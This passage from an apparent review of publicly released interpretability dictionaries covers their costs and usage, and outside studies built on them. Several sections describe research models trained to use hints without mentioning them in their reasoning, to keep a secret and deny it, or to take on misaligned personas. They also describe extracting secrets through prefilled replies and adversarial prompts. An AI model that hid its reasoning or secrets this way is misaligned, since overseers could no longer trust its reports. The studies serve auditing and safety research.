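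The team has since extended this to Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs, and included a new version of the Dallas example. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that triangles represent Lorsa units and circles represent transcoder latents. Selecting a triangle shows where that unit attends and which latents, alone or in pairs, made it attend there. This answers the question the original Dallas graph left open, but it requires another set of dictionaries for every attention layer.

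Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that it uses fewer attention connections. The researchers trained CLTs on the original and modified models and used circuit-tracer to compare their graphs. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the modified model. The modified model's graphs don't necessarily show how the original worked, though.

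### Hours of reading

Computing a graph for a small model takes seconds or minutes, but a researcher can take one to two hours to annotate it fully by hand. This labor is often the largest cost of a circuit-tracing project. At an assumed $100 an hour, annotating 100 graphs would cost $10,000 to $20,000, many times the cost of the computing.

Patel and colleagues automated this step with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It first described each latent using five example texts and the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential latents into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or removed redundant groups. This cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 latents and $0.60 for one of about 585.

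They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. In a detection test on whole groups of similar size, a language model was right about 82% of the time for both the human and the automatic groups. When it had to recognise which latent belonged to a group, it scored 81% to 83% on the automatic groups and 67% on the human ones. This second comparison favours automation because the automatic method had sorted latents by the same kind of description that the test used, while people also use information that the descriptions leave out, such as a latent's position and its connections.

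The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about the circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups latents by how they respond to a set of related prompts. This could separate latents that have similar descriptions but play different roles.

Cheap annotation also makes it practical to look for unexpected behaviour. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which would cost about $50 at five cents each. A stronger language model chose ten for human review, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained many latents for rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The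 river latents suggest that Gemma was already planning the rest of the name. Two interesting graphs out of 1,000 is a low yield, but the search could still be worthwhile at this price.

### More models and other targets

The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues at first supported only Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. It now also supports Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and all five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. Gemma 3 requires a separate backend that is still experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. In April 2026 the library added support for TopK transcoders that Meta researchers had trained.

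This library uses transcoders, and none of the hundreds of SAEs in Gemma Scope can replace them, so only a small part of that suite is useful for circuit tracing.

People can trace small models without buying hardware. Gemma 2 2B runs on Google Colab's free GPUs, and Neuronpedia needs only a browser. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced that visitors could also run interventions on the site and trace Qwen3-4B. Long prompts are harder to trace because each token adds active latents. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs from Gemma 2 2B to predict whether generated code is correct, leaves out prompts longer than 550 characters, a limit that most real programming tasks and conversations exceed.

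Researchers have also adapted the method to questions that the original library did not cover. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to study how Gemma 3 4B processes images and text, with newly trained transcoders and human experts to interpret the graphs. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. The trained model never mentioned the hints, and it answered 98% of questions correctly with them and 38% without. They then used Gemma Scope 2's CLTs, which Google had trained on the unmodified model, to look for anomalies in the new one.

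A graph normally explains why a model produced a particular word, but many safety questions are broader, such as why it refused a request. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore replaces the word at the end of the graph with a probe's score. The rest of the calculation stays the same because a probe's score, like a word's, is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The graph then shows which latents made the probe's concept detectable on that prompt. The two methods combine well because the probe specifies what the researcher wants to explain and the transcoders help show where it came from.

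## Who uses these releases?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people or projects that use the released dictionaries. The public evidence is a few figures from Neuronpedia, traffic estimates, stars and likes on code-sharing sites, and descriptions of individual projects. It suggests that the users are a small community of researchers and people learning to do research, and that much of their work is on a handful of models.

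### Graphs, API calls and visits

Neuronpedia's most specific usage figures date from 13 June 2025, two weeks after Anthropic announced the open circuit-tracing tools. Lin reported then that users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs and that API traffic had reached a record 100,000 calls a day. By August the number of graphs had passed 7,000, so the pace seems to have slowed a lot after the launch, perhaps because many early users were just trying the tool out. The total doesn't show how many people made the graphs, since one researcher with a list of prompts can generate hundreds.

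The API figure is an even weaker measure of the number of users. A script that individually requests all 131,072 latents in one dictionary makes more calls than Neuronpedia received on its record day. Some people evidently work this way, because *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) asks users not to fetch latents individually and points them to the bulk files. Someone who downloads those files and studies them for months makes no API calls.

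Similarweb (2026) ranked neuronpedia.org about 1.17 millionth worldwide in April 2026. It estimated that the average visit lasted 49 seconds and covered two pages. The site where Anthropic publishes its interpretability papers ranked about 177,000th, with visits of over two minutes. Estimates for small sites are rough, and these exclude API use and private copies of the software. Still, they are consistent with a specialist reference site where many people follow a link, read a dashboard and leave. Outsiders can't see which latents attract attention, because Neuronpedia keeps each visitor's searches and steering runs private unless the visitor shares the link.

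### Downloads, likes and stars

Hugging Face shows monthly downloads for many models, but not for every page that holds Llama Scope's weights. In December 2024, Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXM-8x* page carried a notice that the site did not track the model's downloads. Download counts therefore can't be compared fairly between suites.

Download counts are hard to interpret because an automated test may fetch the same file every night, while a laboratory may download a dictionary once for ten people. They also exclude most visitors to Neuronpedia, who never download anything. Hugging Face counts downloads per page, and one page can hold hundreds of dictionaries, so the total doesn't show which ones people wanted.

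The release pages have few likes. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the page for the 2B model's residual-stream dictionaries, had 14 in September 2025. The Llama Scope landing page from He and colleagues had 26 in June 2026. These counts don't show which suite is more popular, because Google's likes are divided among many pages. The Llama Scope landing page also has an Apache 2.0 licence tag, which makes the terms of reuse clearer than they appear from the untagged weights pages.

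Hugging Face also lists models, datasets and demos that link to a paper. In June 2026, it listed one model and no datasets or demos for *Llama Scope*, by He and colleagues. That model is probably Llama Scope itself, since its landing page links to the paper. But people who build on the suite have to add such a link themselves, and many may not.

GitHub users can star a code repository to bookmark it or fork it to make their own copy. The counts below come from Decode Research's GitHub page and from three directories that copy GitHub's numbers: SourcePulse (*circuit-tracer by safety-research* and *SAELens by decoderesearch*), Ecosyste.ms, and RepositoryStats (*OpenMOSS / Language-Model-SAEs*).

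| Repository | Stars | Forks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| circuit-tracer | 2,210 | No figure | About July 2025 |
| SAELens | 1,220 | 196 (November 2025) | February 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | 794 | 98 | April 2026 |
| Llama Scope's code | 105 | 12 | April 2025 |

SourcePulse's *neuronpedia by hijohnnylin* gives an undated count of 1,179 stars for Neuronpedia, probably from later in 2026. Stars seem to follow publicity more than use. Circuit-tracer gained more stars in about two months than SAELens did in two years, even though SAELens is the library Google recommends for loading its dictionaries. Neuronpedia's count is a poor measure of how much the website is used, because people can use the site without ever seeing the code.

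Citations are also an unreliable measure of use. *Llama Scope*, for instance, cites Google's work on number formats, which is unrelated to using Google's dictionaries. Citations can also miss use. Someone who studies Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia might cite Gemma Scope, the website, both or neither, and browsing that only helps a researcher discard a bad idea produces no citation.

### Students, universities and companies

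The clearest evidence of use in teaching comes from ARENA, a course that trains people for technical work on AI safety. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it announced that ARENA's material would switch from the 2024 suite to the new one. The exercises introduce each new group of students to the dictionaries, but they don't show how many students later use them in research.

At least one ARENA student, Zach Goldfine, went on to write a program that others can use to replicate interpretability papers on different models. Lin and colleagues featured it in April 2026. Goldfine's first attempt was a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper about emotions. This is better evidence that the course can lead to research than that researchers want dictionaries, since such a replication doesn't necessarily need them.

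Participants in mentoring programmes have used and produced dictionaries. Bloom made the GPT-2 dictionaries of February 2024 while in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. In August 2025 Lin advertised a MATS fellowship to Neuronpedia's readers. The fellowship was under Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, and applicants didn't need research experience.

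Other users work alone or come from different fields. Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, wrote a tool that searches attribution graphs for small recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. It accepts any graph in Neuronpedia's format. Melissa Wessel built a page for comparing two latents side by side, such as one from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one from the chat version. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes how Giuseppe Birardi, who wrote the preprint on probe prompting, checked its automatically simplified graphs with Neuronpedia's own scores.

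The Stanford NLP Group compared Gemma Scope's SAEs with simpler ways of steering models in AxBench, a benchmark that Neuronpedia hosts. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* also lists a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab on interface design in October 2026, though this may not have involved SAEs.

Companies use each other's releases too. The Gemma graphs that accompanied Anthropic's circuit-tracing announcement relied on Google DeepMind's transcoders. There is no comparable public example for governments. No government body is among the organisations on Neuronpedia's home page, but an agency could run a private copy without anyone else knowing.

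Some large sets of contributions probably came from only a few people. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million "community explanations" for MLP neurons. Players of its old game wrote 10,000 to 20,000 explanations by hand, so a few researchers almost certainly generated the new ones with language models.

### A few models and a few layers

Users had made almost 5,000 circuit-tracing graphs on Neuronpedia by June 2025, all of them for Gemma 2 2B, the only model the site then supported for generating graphs. Patel and colleagues later chose the same model for their study of automatic annotation, and *CodeCircuit* uses it too. It was an obvious choice because it had a free transcoder for every layer, ran on free GPUs and already had dashboards. These projects therefore show what was easy to study, which may differ from what people most wanted to study.

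Users asked for larger models, and in November 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand". It noted that the addition came just in time for researchers answering reviewers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. For this model, it used Goodfire's single dictionary at layer 50.

There is no public data on what share of the released dictionaries anyone has ever loaded, but Neuronpedia's choice of which ones to work on gives some idea. In the same update, it improved the explanations for 26 Gemma Scope dictionaries and added dashboards for three more, at three layers of the 27B model. All 29 were for the residual stream. The full suite has more than 400 dictionaries, not counting sparsity variants. Neuronpedia was even more selective with Alibaba's Qwen-Scope suite. In May 2026 Lin and Chanin announced dashboards for three of its 544 dictionaries, one from a middle layer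 of each of three models.

*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that people could browse more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents in January 2026, with some dashboards still unfinished. The main part of the suite has roughly 7,500 dictionaries, half with 16K latents each and half with 262K, which makes about a billion latents in total. So only about 6% of them were on the website at that point.

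Google also points users to a small part of the suite. For most work, McDougall and colleagues suggest a four-layer subset, which at the recommended widths and L0 comes to eight residual-stream dictionaries per model, or 80 for all ten models. Circuit tracing with one 16K transcoder per layer adds 376. If everyone followed this advice, they would use about 450 of more than 7,500 dictionaries, or 6%. Some of the others are useful as a reserve or for comparing widths and sparsity levels.

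### Could the users have trained their own?

A project can use a released dictionary without depending on it. The project depends on the dictionary if the researchers would have had to give up or do something much smaller without it.

The case that researchers depend on these releases is strongest for beginners and people working alone. In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 funding request for Neuronpedia, Lin argued that the growing amount of data would shut out researchers without good infrastructure or engineers. Lin was asking for money, but the argument is plausible. Without Neuronpedia's free tools, somebody like Kenney would have needed a transcoder for every layer, software to build the graphs and an explanation for each latent before starting on the patterns.

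Computing power was probably not the main obstacle to training transcoders for small models. Training a 16K transcoder for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would cost roughly $600 to $1,200 by the formula and prices used earlier, assuming 8 billion tokens and a single pass through the model. A funded university group could pay that, but it would also need someone who knew how to train and check the transcoders, and that work might take weeks. Cost is a bigger obstacle for a study that needs all of Gemma Scope, because the whole suite probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to make.

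Many groups trained their own dictionaries. Volunteers such as Andy Arditi, David Chanin and Bartosz Cywinski did so, and Adam Karvonen published dictionaries for four Qwen3 models, each covering a single middle layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the company's own cross-layer transcoders. The work on Kimi K2 Thinking also shows that Goodfire doesn't need to wait for public releases. For the joint assessment of August 2025, four teams split the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder.

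Free software has made this easier. EleutherAI's library for cross-layer transcoders is designed for groups with few GPUs. Another EleutherAI library, sparsify, trains SAEs and transcoders without storing activations, and has 695 stars according to SourcePulse's *sparsify by EleutherAI*.

Groups that trained their own weights still benefited from shared code or hosting. Researchers at Meta trained their own transcoders but studied them with circuit-tracer, and one of the researchers helped add support for the new type. Chanin maintains SAELens, and Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries from all four of the individual researchers named above. These groups could do without Google's dictionaries, so the shared tools may have mattered more to them than the suites.

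Some researchers avoid dictionaries altogether. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, describe a set of directions found with independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. They fitted it on 1 million tokens, while Google used billions for each dictionary. They published it for Gemma 2 2B even though that model has some of the best free dictionaries.

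### How to count dependent papers

With a few weeks of work, someone could estimate how many papers depend on these releases. They could start by collecting every paper that cites Neuronpedia, SAELens, circuit-tracer or one of the suites. They could then search public code for the names used to load particular dictionaries, which would also find projects that cite none of these.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many projects both searches missed. Suppose the citation search finds 200 papers that really used a dictionary, the code search finds 100 and 50 are on both lists. The citation search then found half of the papers in the code list. If it also found half of all such papers, the total is about

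200 × 100 / 50 = 400

This estimate would probably be too low, because researchers who publish their code are also more likely to cite their tools properly.

A reader would then sort the papers by whether the researchers mentioned the release, browsed it, loaded a dictionary from it for a side experiment or built their main result on it. Recording the model, layer, site and width of the dictionaries used in each paper would show what share of the released dictionaries people use. A second reader should independently classify a sample, because telling a side experiment from a main result takes some judgement.

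Dependence is harder to judge from a paper's text alone. If a paper's authors also trained their own dictionaries, they may well have used the suite without depending on it. For other papers, the simplest method is to ask the authors what they would have done without the suite, though people may overstate the importance of a free tool they liked.

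## What have outside researchers found with the released dictionaries?

Researchers have used the released dictionaries both to learn about language models and to test whether the dictionaries work as intended. For example, one study of a model found that Gemma 2 represents whether it recognises a name, while a study of SAEs found that a latent for words beginning with S misses some of those words. Nobody seems to have counted the studies of each kind, but discoveries about models are probably more common. Of the seven studies below that used a public release, five are about models and two are about SAEs, although the best-established result, feature absorption, is about SAEs.

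Three of the seven studies aren't fully independent of the developers, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who helped make Gemma Scope, co-authored them.

### Does Gemma recognise the name?

A chat model asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may decline to answer or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that show whether the model recognises a name. They used Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

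They took players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then checked which latents fired on the last token of each name and gave every latent a score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

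A latent that fires on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on four types of name and chose the one with the highest minimum score, which ruled out latents that worked for only one type, such as athletes. They reversed the subtraction to find a latent for known names. In the 2B model, the unknown-name latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the known-name latent fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

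To test whether these latents affect behaviour, the researchers asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names. It normally refused some of them, but it refused almost all when they added the direction of the unknown-name latent to its activations. They used ten random latents at the same strength as a comparison. The added direction was about twice as long as a normal activation, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the model uses the latent in ordinary conversation. But refusals also fell sharply when they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in that direction, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

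Steering with the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it made Gemma generate made-up facts about a fictional player called Wilson Brown. All these effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. The researchers also found a likely mechanism. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to famous names.

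The latents came from dictionaries for the base model but also worked in the chat model, so the first suite's shortage of chat dictionaries mattered less here than it might have.

Ferrando and colleagues could probably have answered their main question with less work by training a probe. They had already labelled the names as known or unknown, which is all a probe needs, and could have trained it on players and tested it on songs. Their main experiments don't include this comparison. A dictionary was more useful in a smaller experiment on wrong answers, which used one of Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for an older Gemma chat model. One latent was moderately good at separating correct answers from mistakes (an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). Its Neuronpedia examples were about undisclosed or unknown information, which suggests what the latent represents, whereas a probe's direction comes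 with no such examples.

Anthropic later used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku and described a similar mechanism, in which latents for familiar names suppress a default refusal.

### Misaligned personas

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared GPT-4o's latents before and after such training and found several for "misaligned personas", including a toxic one. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's weights.

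Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, reproduced part of the result on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained their own dictionaries on 500 million activations instead of using a public release. Each dictionary would have cost less than $100 by the formula and prices used earlier. One Llama latent fired on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character without safeguards, and others fired on manipulation and grandiose language. Setting ten such latents to zero in a single layer made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

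Arditi and Chen then published the dictionaries, which Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* page lists as a September 2025 release. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used them alongside Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B, which let them study four models without training any dictionaries themselves.

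The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies removes changes that any training on text from that field would cause. For each field, they listed the 200 latents whose average activation had risen most in the harmful copy. Most had nothing obvious to do with misalignment. They read the latents' explanations, many of them from Neuronpedia, and picked about 30 candidates per model from the latents that had risen or fallen most.

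They then steered the well-behaved copies with each candidate and collected 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A language model judged whether each answer was misaligned and whether it was coherent. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment. The strongest was a Gemma 3 latent for harmful jailbreak personas, which made 62% of answers misaligned while keeping them mostly coherent. Harmful fine-tuning had made at most 35% of answers misaligned in any of the models.

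As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random latents per model from the same lists of 200. This table shows the average share of misaligned answers at each latent's best strength, allowing no more than 10% incoherent answers:

| Model | Latents chosen from explanations | Random latents from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
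| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because most of the chosen latents did nothing. Even so, the control shows that a latent's explanation helped a lot in predicting whether steering with it would work, while the rise in its activation did not predict this. The published averages exclude Gemma 3, which had the most striking result.

Steering in the opposite direction could also repair the harmful copies. One Gemma 2 latent reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in all three fields. But some of the latents that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it, so the harmful training may not have acted through them.

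The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated these latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The format or the machine-written style therefore seems to matter as well as the subject matter.

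A method that needs less compute could have provided part of this. Vetter and colleagues cite several studies that found misalignment directions without SAEs. A researcher can find one by subtracting the average activations of the good copy from those of the harmful copy. This gives a single direction for steering, whereas the dictionary separates sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak personas. That separation helped explain the different kinds of bad answer, but it's less clear that controlling them required it.

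The persona-latent explanation may also hold for some training methods and not others. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, using insecure code. LoRA caused broad misalignment and moved the model towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning did not cause broad misalignment and moved the model away from the persona.

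### Finding a hidden fact

A model's activations may reveal something it is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to play a word game. Each copy gave hints about its own secret word but never said it. The word did not appear in the training text, so the copy had to infer it from the hints.

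The researchers used one Gemma Scope dictionary, with 16K latents at layer 32. While the model gave its hints, they recorded which latents were most active on average and matched them to words. They compared this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output vectors to an intermediate activation to see which words it already favours. The logit lens needs access to the model's activations but no dictionary. They also tried methods that used only text:

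| Method | Guesses per prompt | Models whose word it found at least once in ten prompts | Accuracy over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 1 | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, after three turns of the game | 1 | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 1 | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% | 16.5% |
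| SAE | 1 | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% | 35% |
| SAE | 5 | 55% | 35% |

The dictionary contained useful information, but a model given only the hints did much better. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to that method because a model with a dangerous secret would not provide hints. The logit lens is a more serious alternative because it also uses the model's activations and did at least as well with less effort. It may have had an advantage because every secret was a single token, which is what the logit lens displays.

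In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers kept the word game and added two other kinds of secret. They trained Gemma 2 9B to act as though it knew the user's gender while denying it, and Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions without revealing them. They again used publicly released dictionaries, Gemma Scope for Gemma and Goodfire's for Llama. Goodfire offered only one dictionary for the Llama model, so they could not choose which of its layers to examine.

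The researchers used a smaller language model as an auditor to guess each secret. They gave it an ordinary exchange with the model being audited and, in some trials, descriptions of the most informative latents. To choose these latents, they multiplied each latent's average activation by a factor that favoured rare latents, which removed many that fire on almost any text. The descriptions generally helped the auditor. Descriptions from the original models, which had no secret, gave little or no help, so the useful signal came from the secret training.

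This is a control, not a causal test, because the researchers did not change any latents to see whether the model behaved differently. For an auditor, though, finding the secret matters more, and simpler methods were better at that. Writing the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", revealed the gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time. The auditor also did better with lists of words from the activations than with descriptions of latents.

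One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the answer, so its activations may contain little about the secret. Text methods avoid this problem if they can get the model to start answering.

The follow-up also casts doubt on the word-game results. In an early draft, the researchers had trained the word-game and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that methods that read the activations worked unrealistically well in the word game. The researchers fixed this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. The 20 models in the first study were not trained on such a mix, so the SAE and logit-lens scores in the table are probably too high as well.

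### What does fine-tuning change?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how ordinary fine-tuning changes the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra, an independent researcher, trained separate copies of the model on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The study used nine released dictionaries, three widths at each of three layers, and took feature explanations from Neuronpedia.

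Chopra compared each model's activations before and after training, first directly and then through the dictionaries. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. These are the values at the end of training, using the widest dictionaries:

| Training task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
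|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents changed much more than the activations, and Chopra concluded that fine-tuning causes large changes that are hidden in the raw activations. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. Latents also have thresholds, so a small change in an activation can switch a latent off completely.

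The more surprising claim is that safety training mainly changes early layers. Chopra identified the main directions in which the activations had moved, added each one to the original activations and recorded which latents switched on or off. The paper reports that safety training switched 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. It was the only task that switched more latents at layer 7 than at layer 22.

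These numbers count only the ten latents switched most often by each direction that switched an unusually large number of them, so thirty latents means three such directions and ten means one. Even the three may not have been unusual. Chopra kept only enough directions to account for 90% of the change, and at layer 7 one direction accounted for 89%, so there were probably only two or three. With so few, none can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and the test for an unusual direction requires 1.5. If no direction passes, the procedure takes the top five, which here would mean all of them.

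The table above doesn't support the claim either. At layer 7, safety training changed the latents slightly less than mathematics or logical inference did, and all three changed them much more at layer 22.

Chopra also reports that training on tasks without any programming disrupted latents for code. For logical inference at layer 22, 40% of the switched latents were about code, but that is only four of ten. Chopra did not compare the results with other training on the same kind of text, as in the persona study, or test whether the changed latents affected the model's answers. Resetting the early latents in the safety-trained model and measuring refusals would have tested this more directly.

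Most of the analysis needed no dictionary, since standard statistics can measure how far activations have moved and in which directions. The dictionaries and Neuronpedia supplied names for the changes and let one person do the study quickly, but the names don't make up for the missing tests.

### Words with several meanings

A good dictionary might have different latents for different meanings of a word, such as "space" meaning the region beyond the Earth and "space" meaning a gap between someone's teeth. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. They recorded which latent fired most strongly on the word in each sentence.

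They mainly tested their own dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but in an appendix they also tested three public ones, including a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. This table shows how often the same latent was strongest in both sentences. A perfect dictionary would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| Model | Word has the same meaning | Word has different meanings |
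|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

By this measure, the Gemma Scope dictionary hardly distinguished between meanings. But Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning. It may represent the word itself, while a weaker latent represents the meaning. They chose words that are single tokens in GPT-2, which may not suit Gemma, and tested only one of Gemma Scope's many dictionaries. A probe trained on all the active latents would have been a fairer test of whether they contained information about meaning.

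The paper's better-known result is that the old ReLU design did better than TopK or JumpReLU. This may not apply to public dictionaries, because the researchers tested dictionaries they had trained themselves, mostly on sentences from the dataset behind the test. Their ReLU dictionary also had 531 latents active per token, far more than the 30 to 60 that Google recommends for Gemma Scope 2. The result doesn't seem to have influenced later suites, which kept using JumpReLU or TopK.

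### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more serious problem: a latent that seems to represent a simple property doesn't always fire when that property is present. They tested this with words' first letters, because anyone can check the right answer. They used all of Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 16K or 65K latents, and trained a few dictionaries on small Qwen and Llama models to check that the problem wasn't specific to Gemma Scope.

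The main example is latent 6510 at layer 3, which fires on words beginning with S. Its dashboard would look convincing, and it scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed words and false alarms (1 is perfect). But it doesn't fire on "short"; latent 1085 fires on that word and its variants instead.

This happens for the same reason that a latent for French cities can stop firing on Paris. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions, one for beginning with S and one for the word itself. The dictionary can represent it in either of these ways:

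| Solution | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | S latent | S latent and "short" latent | 0 |
| Absorption | S latent | "short" latent, whose direction now includes S | 0 |

Absorption has the lower loss because it uses one fewer latent on "short". For simplicity, the table ignores any other meaning of "snake". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this result in a small simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this case.

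In the real dictionary, the direction of the "short" latent has a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction of a probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's similarity to the probe. But on the word "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent normally would, so it adds about the same amount of S.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They gave Gemma a few examples of words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of "short", and measured how much higher it scored S than other letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced this gap far more than zeroing any other latent. When they first removed the part of the latent that pointed in the S direction, setting the rest to zero had almost no effect. This shows that the latent had taken over supplying the information that "short" begins with S.

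Absorption occurred in every dictionary the researchers tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Allowing more latents to fire did not solve the problem, because the first-letter latents then missed fewer words but fired on more words that began with other letters. The published rates are probably too low, since the researchers counted only cases where the main latent did not fire at all and one other latent clearly had the largest effect. Their test also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to another token.

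The study examined the dictionaries themselves, so no cheaper method could have replaced them. It covered roughly 260 dictionaries, which would have cost about $10,000 to $20,000 to train, by the earlier formula and prices. The release therefore made it much easier to show that absorption is a general problem rather than a fault in a few dictionaries.

Later researchers have tried to fix absorption, as Google DeepMind did with Matryoshka training. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption in a new design. The problem matters most when missing a case has serious consequences. A latent for deception could fire on most lies but not on one kind, and its dashboard would show only the cases where it fired. To find the missing ones, a researcher needs labelled examples of deception, which are also needed to train a probe.

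## Do the released dictionaries beat probes and prompts?

A researcher who has labelled examples of a property can train a probe cheaply, and one who can describe the property can ask a language model about it. The released dictionaries are free to download, but they usually did worse than these methods on properties that researchers had specified in advance. They did somewhat better in searches for problems that nobody had thought to label, though fewer studies have tested this.

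### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

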